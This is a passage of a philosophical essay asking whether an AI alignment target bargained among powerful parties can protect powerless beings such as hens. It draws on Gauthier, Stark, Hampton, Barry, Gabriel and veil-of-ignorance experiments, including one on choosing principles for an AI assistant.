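Perhaps the parties could choose C's rights behind a veil of ignorance. This would protect hens only if the parties had to consider that they might be hens, and the designers would have to impose that condition. If nobody bargains over the first stage, it rests on an ethical judgement, though perhaps one that most people share.

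I think this regress argument refutes the claim that protection for C can come from bargaining alone, even in stages. It doesn't yet show how much of the target the ethical judgement decides, or whether the designers are the ones who have to make that judgement.

### Existing law as the first stage

Designers might say that they don't need to make the judgement, because the law already limits what people can trade. Companies can't sell their employees, and many countries have laws against cruelty to animals. A bargain over an AI target could take place within these limits.

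This answer relies on the law being good enough. Ellerman (2012) notes that in the decade before the American Civil War, six states had laws explicitly permitting free Black people to become slaves "voluntarily". Louisiana's 1859 law let free people of colour choose a master and become slaves for life. An AI system designed that year to enforce any bargain the law allowed would have enforced those contracts.

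The usual objection to such contracts is that some rights are inalienable, meaning people can't give them up even if they consent. Such a rule would protect a weak party like B from signing away too much. But C doesn't sign anything, so C needs a limit on what A and B may do to others. Current law sets few such limits to protect hens or the interests of people born centuries from now.

Existing law has one advantage. If A is a company that already has to obey a cruelty law, it can hardly complain that the designers have imposed a new ethical theory on it by keeping that law in force. A state could complain, because it can change its own laws and might not want an AI system to enforce the present ones forever. Designers who made those laws permanent would prevent later generations from improving them.

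### How much a thin first stage decides

Another answer is that the first stage, though moral, can be minimal. If it contains only a rule against causing severe suffering, the parties still have nearly everything else to settle, so step 5 of the collapse objection fails.

Lehning criticizes Gauthier's theory because he thinks everything after the proviso and the initial bargaining position merely spells them out. A protection set before bargaining can likewise determine most of the result, even if the rule is short. The proviso requires no aid for C, for example, but under it, as under the equal baseline, A loses twice as much as A would if 10 units were reserved for C.

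The second stage is still a real bargain in both cases, because A's share still depends on its starting point and the parties can trade their units without asking the designers. This seems to me the best answer to step 5, but it requires accepting step 4, because the reason for protecting C is still moral.

### Rights that nobody negotiated

People who buy a house have rarely negotiated the property laws that make the sale possible, but we can still explain the sale by saying that the buyer preferred the house and the seller preferred the money. A defender of protected bargains can likewise treat the rule that 10 units belong to C as part of the background, and say that A and B trade within it because each gains.

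This is a fair account of the trade, but it doesn't justify the background. Torek finds a similar gap in Gauthier's defence of private land. Gauthier imagines Eve, who heads a family on an island and wants a plot for her family alone. If her possession is secure, she can farm more intensively, and other families may gain by trading with her. Torek argues that if "secure" means others have a duty to keep off, Gauthier has assumed the duty he wanted to establish. If it means only that they do keep off, the benefits depend on their choosing to. Similarly, A's 55 units and B's 35 explain why they might sign, but not why C should have the other 10.

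House buyers also have a reason to support property law, because the law that stops them from taking a neighbour's garden stops the neighbour from taking theirs. A has no such reason to support C's share. C's protection restrains A without giving A anything in return, as a rule against cruelty to hens restrains a farmer. People who dislike a property law can also campaign to change it, which might be impossible if an AI system enforced a permanent first stage.

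The comparison with ordinary contracts supports the modest claim that a bargain doesn't lose its mutual-advantage rationale just because the parties didn't choose all the rules around it. Hardly any contract would have such a rationale if the parties had to choose all the rules.

### Who could impose a first stage?

A will probably sign for 50 or 55 units if its real fallback is 30, though it may complain. But if A can get 60 without signing, someone has to force it to accept either amount.

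Other parties could refuse to deal with A until it accepted the limits, which is roughly what Gauthier expects of narrowly compliant people. This works only if A needs their cooperation. A government can do more, because it can punish companies that break the rules, but nobody has that power over the strongest states. *24. Morals by Agreement* draws the uncomfortable conclusion that Gauthier's reasoning seems to make it rational for governments to coerce people in ways that would be irrational for ordinary citizens, because a government has the same kind of advantage over its citizens that a technologically superior party has over a weaker one.

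States could try to agree on limits before any of them had a decisive lead in AI. While they were roughly equal, each would have a reason to accept a ban on taking from the others, since each could end up as the victim. Such an agreement might be very valuable. But like insurance against losing power, it would protect hens only if some state insisted on including them.

A developer who controlled the only advanced AI system might be able to insist on C's share, like the company that gave C's trustee a veto. But a developer powerful enough to make A and B give up 10 units for C could also take those units for itself, and mutual advantage gives it a reason to do so.

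## Hybrid designs that rest on two justifications

A defender of protected bargains can accept step 4 of the collapse objection and reply that a target may have two justifications. C gets 10 of the 100 units because C can suffer, and suffering matters morally. A and B accept 55 and 35 because each does better than with no deal. On this view, the objection wrongly assumes that every part of a target needs the same justification.

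Many institutions rest on two justifications. A public hospital treats patients according to need, but it pays its surgeons whatever it takes to keep them. Kymlicka and Barry think that mixing mutual advantage with impartiality is incoherent, and it would be if the hospital's managers used both to set the same surgeon's salary. Similarly, designers would contradict themselves if they told A that its 55 units were both what it took to get A to sign and the share A would deserve whatever its power. But they can consistently use need to set C's share and bargaining to divide the rest.

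### Stark's two tasks

Stark (2007), in *How to Include the Severely Disabled in a Contractarian Theory of Justice*, argues that a good theory of distributive justice should justify meeting the needs of people who can't help to produce what they live on. Stark argues that it should also justify adequately compensating the people who do produce it, on the principle that someone who helps to create goods has a claim to a share of them.

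She builds on Rawls, who assumes that all the people his principles cover can cooperate fully over a complete life. This leaves out people who couldn't take part even in a society committed to including them, such as some people with severe brain or spinal injuries. Barry found the assumption bizarre, because disability is a clear example of the undeserved misfortune that Rawls doesn't want to count against anyone.

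Rawls could drop the assumption that everyone is able to cooperate, but Stark thinks this would spoil his difference principle, under which inequalities in income and wealth must benefit the worst-off group as much as possible. If the people behind the veil of ignorance might be unable to cooperate, they would apply the principle to everybody, regardless of whether they had contributed or had unusual needs. The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that the principle seems to require medical procedures that barely keep people alive and cost so much that paying for them could reduce everyone else to poverty.

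Stark's solution uses the stages in Rawls's theory, in which people choose principles of justice, then write a constitution, and later make laws. She keeps the assumption of full cooperation for the choice of principles but drops it for the constitution. The drafters must imagine that they might be unable to cooperate, so they would guarantee a social minimum, such as food, clothing and shelter, as high as the difference principle allows. Some of them would unknowingly represent people who can't understand principles at all, and would act as their trustees.

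In Stark's theory, protection comes after the contributors' representatives have settled the terms of cooperation. To the objection that this is too late for the people who need protection, Stark replies that nobody can set a sensible minimum without estimating how much there will be to distribute. She also treats the earlier principles as provisional, so if the economy left too little to care for disabled people, the drafters could go back and revise the difference principle, or even the idea of reciprocity behind it.

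Stark's theory shows how one design can rest on two justifications, but neither is mutual advantage. She thinks contributors have a moral claim to a return on what they put in. The Nash rule, however, gives A more than B because A's fallback is 30 and B's is 10, and it would do so even if A had contributed less to the 100 units. To defend A's 55 units on Stark's grounds, a designer would have to show that A had earned them.

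### How much is enough?

In *An Incomplete Inclusion of Non-Cooperators into a Rawlsian Theory of Justice*, Lim defends Stark against several critics but thinks her proposal lacks a standard for an adequate minimum. The drafters could make the minimum "as high and as comprehensive as possible" and still not know whether it is enough for the people who depend on it.

By Rawls's standard, citizens who can cooperate have enough if they can use their rights, take part in social cooperation and pursue their own idea of a good life. Lim points out that most of this makes no sense for someone with a profound cognitive disability. It also misdescribes why we help, since we don't feed and nurse such a person to turn them into a cooperating citizen.

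Lim doubts that people with different ideas of a good life could agree on another standard. Even a modest-sounding standard such as good health might require treating a patient in a persistent vegetative state until their body failed. A standard based on human dignity would suit only some moral outlooks. Lim therefore considers leaving the judgement to each person's guardian. This could work well for a disabled person whose family knows and loves them, but the person who knows a hen best is often the farmer, who saves money by spending less on her.

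The upper limit in Stark's formula is also a problem. Suppose B is the worse-off contributor, and a tax on A can raise at most 20 units because A would produce less if the tax were higher. The difference principle, applied strictly to contributors, would give B all 20. Any unit given to C would leave B with less than B could have had, so the highest minimum for C within that limit is zero. Stark clearly doesn't intend this, since she wants the minimum to cover C's needs. But to give C anything, the drafters have to decide how much B should lose for C, which is the question the limit was supposed to settle.

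Designers of a bargained target can't easily avoid Lim's objection, because moral disagreement is what led them to bargaining. They can choose a floor of 10 units and defend it, but they can't claim that every party's outlook supports that number. A hybrid can still be coherent, but even people who agree that it should have a moral part can dispute how large that part should be.

### Positions between self-interest and impartiality

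The philosopher Allan Gibbard thought Barry's distinction between mutual advantage and impartiality left out a third option. Lister describes it as pursuing one's own good within a principled commitment to treating well those who treat one well. A party with this commitment, known as fair reciprocity, has more than strategic reasons to keep its agreements. If an agreement is worth 60 to a party and its fallback rises to 65, it gains by leaving. But if it accepts fair reciprocity and the terms were fair, it has a reason to stay as long as the other side does its part.

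Nielsen claims that fair reciprocity reduces to mutual advantage wherever it is definite enough to assess. That seems hasty, because the party whose fallback has risen to 65 should do opposite things under the two principles. Barry's own reply is more damaging. He says that even from a fair baseline, people who return like for like can exclude anyone who has no benefits to offer.

Lister answers by distinguishing people who can't reciprocate from people who won't. He thinks the point of sharing fairly is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. Someone who could contribute but refuses fails to recognise the others as equals, but a severely disabled person who can't contribute shows no disrespect. On this account, disabled people's claims don't depend entirely on a duty of aid. It's harder to see how the account would help hens, who can't recognise anyone as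 an equal.

The social contract theorist Jean Hampton combined self-interest with a moral premise in a different way. She assumed that people have equal worth and used an imaginary self-interested contract to detect relationships that fail to respect it. According to *Justice in the family* (2005), she tests a relationship by considering what we would agree to if we set aside its emotional benefits. Suppose a woman does all the caring for her father while her brother does none. She may put up with this because she loves her father. If she would reject the arrangement with that love set aside, her brother is probably exploiting her love.

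Hampton's test is useful when only one party to a bargain cares about the powerless. Suppose A and B agree that A gets 60 units and B gets 40, and B then gives 10 of its units to animals because A won't give any. B prefers this to leaving the animals with nothing, but it wouldn't accept 30 units if it set aside its concern for them. By Hampton's test, A seems to be taking advantage of that concern. If the parties reserved 10 units for animals before bargaining, each would give up 5.

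A could reply that B is free to spend its units on animals, as it could on opera, and that nobody else has to contribute. Whether B is being exploited or merely has an expensive taste depends on whether A also has a duty to the animals. The contract test can't settle this, because the animals aren't parties to the contract. Critics have also called Hampton's requirement to set feelings aside ad hoc, although *Justice in the family* offers a new defence of her account.

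Barry treated mutual advantage, reciprocity and impartiality as rival theories and argued for impartiality. In *Rational, Fair, and Reasonable* (1996), Jonathan Wolff questions whether we should want to choose just one, and sees advantages in keeping all three. In a bargained target, mutual advantage might explain why A signs, reciprocity why A keeps its word when its fallback improves, and impartiality why C gets a share.

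Designers who use several models need a way to choose between them when they conflict, for example when mutual advantage gives 60 units to A and impartiality gives A less. If a moral principle always decides, a critic can say that the target has only one foundation, which happens to permit some bargaining. Governments similarly let farmers and supermarkets negotiate egg prices within the limits of a welfare law.

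Whether this criticism succeeds depends on why the designers let the parties bargain. If they think respect for people who disagree requires bargaining, the whole justification is moral, so the target has collapsed under the ground test even though power still affects A's and B's shares. If they allow bargaining because A won't sign otherwise, mutual advantage still justifies part of the target.

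Moehler's two-level theory, set out in *Minimal Morality* (2018), offers another way to decide which justification applies. People live by the moral ideals they share, and when they share none, they fall back on rules that each can accept out of self-interest, including the stabilised Nash solution. This avoids imposing a morality on anyone who rejects it. But hens would lose their protection in the cases where they most need it. If A sees nothing wrong with cruelty to hens, A and B have no shared ideal that protects hens, and the self-interested rules don't protect them either.

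### Mixed designs for AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, that an agreement may be justified if everyone gains from a fair starting point. Suppose a fair starting point gives A and B 20 units each and C 10. A and B then bargain over the remaining 50 and end up with 45 each, while C keeps its 10. Unlike Gauthier's proviso, a fair starting point can include something for a being who would have nothing if left alone. Fairness justifies C's 10 units, and mutual advantage explains why A and B bargain. But if A could get 50 without a deal, it would have no self-interested reason to accept 45.

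Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) proposes combining principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse as fair with limits that protect sentient beings. People could look for these principles in an overlapping consensus, such as one on human rights, or choose them from behind a veil of ignorance. The principles depend on fairness between people who disagree, so both parts of the design have a moral justification. This makes Gabriel's task easier than defending a hybrid bargain, because he doesn't need to show that A gains, though he does need A to care about fairness.

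The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models is a mixed target already in use, although the company wrote it rather than deriving it from a bargain. It encourages Claude to act in ways that people with very different values could accept, and it adds a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create biological weapons. It also lists the interests of non-human beings among the things Claude should weigh, but the hard constraints don't set a minimum level of protection for animals. A design can therefore combine broad acceptability with fixed limits and still leave the treatment of hens to case-by-case judgement.

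### Why stop at a floor?

A critic can ask why C's floor should be 10 units rather than 11 if the extra unit would do C more good than it does A. If the designer's reason for the floor applies to every unit, step 5 of the collapse objection succeeds after all.

But a duty to prevent severe suffering can have a limit, like Lister's duty to rescue a drowning swimmer. Once the swimmer is safe on the beach, the rescuer has done what the duty required, even if the rescuer is much richer than the swimmer. A duty to do the most good possible would go further and require an equal split, with 33⅓ units for C, if A, B and C all benefit from units at the same diminishing rate. So the critic is right about designers who justify the floor by the total good it does, but not about designers who appeal only to a duty of aid.

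Even a limited duty can be hard to turn into a number. Suppose 10 units would spare 95% of the hens from severe suffering and 15 units would spare 99%. Neither amount fulfils the duty completely, and going from 95% to 99% takes another 2.5 units from each of A and B. To decide whether that is reasonable, the designer has to weigh the hens' interests against the parties' to some extent. But this is a narrower judgement than deciding the best overall division, because it leaves out every benefit to the hens beyond relief from severe suffering.

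### Where to draw the line

Another objection is that the boundary between the moral part and the bargained part is arbitrary. As the ramp example showed, who can contribute depends partly on how a society is organised. Stark adds that what counts as a contribution is partly conventional, since some legal systems might treat an unconscious person as contributing through a trustee.

A sharp boundary could have perverse results. Suppose a fourth party, D, can add one unit to what A and B produce. D has a little bargaining power, so it isn't strictly powerless. If A and B were free to make a deal without D, they would never give it more than that one unit. C adds nothing but gets 10, so D would do better to hide its ability to contribute.

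Designers can solve this by guaranteeing everyone the floor, including people who contribute. If D gets 10 units and keeps the extra unit it produces, it has 11, and nobody has to decide whether D counts as powerful or powerless. This also fits Stark's view that both need and contribution matter.

A floor for everyone would affect A and B too. Suppose B's people need 40 units to avoid severe suffering. With 10 units reserved for C, the Nash rule gives B only 35. A designer who protects C from severe suffering has the same reason to raise B to 40. A then gets 50, still 20 more than its fallback. Someone who wants the moral premise to protect only the powerless would need to explain why B's suffering counts for less than C's.

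The designers still have to separate the matters the floor covers from those they leave to the parties. Rawls defends his own distinction between people above and below the minimum needed for cooperation partly by appealing to its simplicity, which he thinks helps people with different outlooks agree. The boundary of severe suffering is vague, but that doesn't make it arbitrary. People disagree about when a child becomes an adult, and a law that sets the age at 18 could reasonably have set it at 17, but 5 would be much harder to defend.

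### What the powerful have to accept

The hardest objection for a hybrid to answer is that mutual advantage gives A no reason to accept the moral part. Even Nielsen, who thinks self-interest gives people a motive to behave justly, concedes that justice isn't always in a person's interest. When it isn't, someone who cares only about their own interests has no motive to behave justly.

Barry would reply that A can have reasons beyond its own interests. He thinks Gauthier merely asserts that pursuing one's own ends is obviously rational while caring about impartial justification isn't. He points out that people almost everywhere care about defending their conduct by more than an appeal to power. If he is right, A might accept C's share for the reason the designers give without being irrational.

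Barry's reply isn't enough to support a hybrid. People who want to justify their conduct to one another may feel no need to justify it to hens. Nielsen also thinks that reason permits people to be just but doesn't require it. So A wouldn't be irrational if it cared only about its own share. In that case, the designers could tell A why C gets 10 units, but they couldn't expect the explanation to persuade it.

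A can still sign without accepting the explanation. An egg producer may think a supermarket's welfare rules are sentimental nonsense and supply the supermarket anyway because the contract is profitable. In the same way, A can accept C's share as a condition of the deal, but will then honor it only until a better deal comes along. A hybrid is therefore more secure if at least some powerful parties also accept its moral justification.

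### Choosing principles behind a veil

Experiments offer some evidence about which moral terms people would accept if they didn't know their own position. In *Choosing Justice* (1992), the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer describe experiments with groups of five students. Each group discussed principles for distributing income in a society and tried to agree unanimously on one. The experimenters then randomly assigned the students to income classes and paid them according to the principle their group had chosen.

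The students considered four main principles. They could maximise the average income, maximise the lowest income, or maximise the average while either guaranteeing a minimum income or limiting the gap between rich and poor. The invented figures below, in thousands of dollars, illustrate the choice in a society with three equal-sized classes.

| Arrangement | Poorest class | Middle class | Richest class | Average |
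|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 | 25 | 38 | 25 |
| Y | 15 | 23 | 31 | 23 |
| Z | 17 | 19 | 21 | 19 |

Someone who wants the highest average picks X, and someone who wants the highest minimum picks Z. Among the options with a minimum of at least 14, Y has the highest average.

Nearly four-fifths of the groups chose the highest average income with a floor. About one in eight chose the highest average without one, and hardly any chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible, the principle closest to Rawls's. Otsuka notes that Rawls regarded maximising average utility above a suitable minimum as the strongest rival to the difference principle.

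The result is encouraging for hybrids, because these students combined a minimum for the worst-off with a different aim above it. But that aim was a high average, which a bargain between A and B doesn't necessarily produce. The groups also had to choose the size of the floor, and they didn't all choose the same amount. In the invented example, a floor of 10 leads to X and a floor of 16 leads to Z, so people who agreed on the principle could still disagree about the outcome, and they would still have to answer Lim's question about what is enough.

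Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, applied the method to AI in five studies with 2,508 participants. Participants belonged to small groups whose members had unequal prospects, for instance because some had better fields in a game about harvesting trees. Each chose a principle for the group's AI assistant, either to maximise the group's total or to give priority to the worst-off member. Some chose without knowing their own position, while others knew whether they were well or badly placed.

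Participants behind the veil chose to prioritize the worst-off more often than those who knew their positions, and they more often explained their choice in terms of fairness. Political views and attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain the difference. When participants behind the veil later learned their positions and could choose again, they were also more likely to keep their original choice, even if switching would have benefited them.

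This seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which students hardly ever gave full priority to the worst-off. But Weidinger and colleagues didn't offer a high total with a floor, so people who preferred it had to choose something else. The students also had to decide unanimously, whereas Weidinger's participants chose individually.

The finding that people kept to their choices is relevant to A's motives because it suggests that some people who accept a principle before they know how powerful they are will still support it afterwards. However, the stakes were small, and A already knows that its fallback is 30. To get the same effect in a real negotiation, designers would have to persuade the parties either to commit before anyone knew who would lead in AI or to set aside what they already knew.

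These choices can't justify the moral part of a hybrid on their own. An experimenter can find out what people choose when they don't know their positions, but not whether we ought to follow those choices. The usual argument for following them is that social position, wealth and talent shouldn't decide what is fair, which is a moral premise. Reporting that 80% of groups chose a floor won't answer someone who rejects that premise.

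The experiments also depended on who the participants thought they might turn out to be. Everyone behind the veil was going to be a paid human participant, so even a selfish person had a reason to protect the worst-off position. Stark's drafters have to imagine being unable to contribute at all. An experiment could test her prediction by including players who can never harvest anything, and participants might then choose a generous minimum for them. The same method couldn't show what participants would give a hen, because nobody would believe they might turn out to be one.
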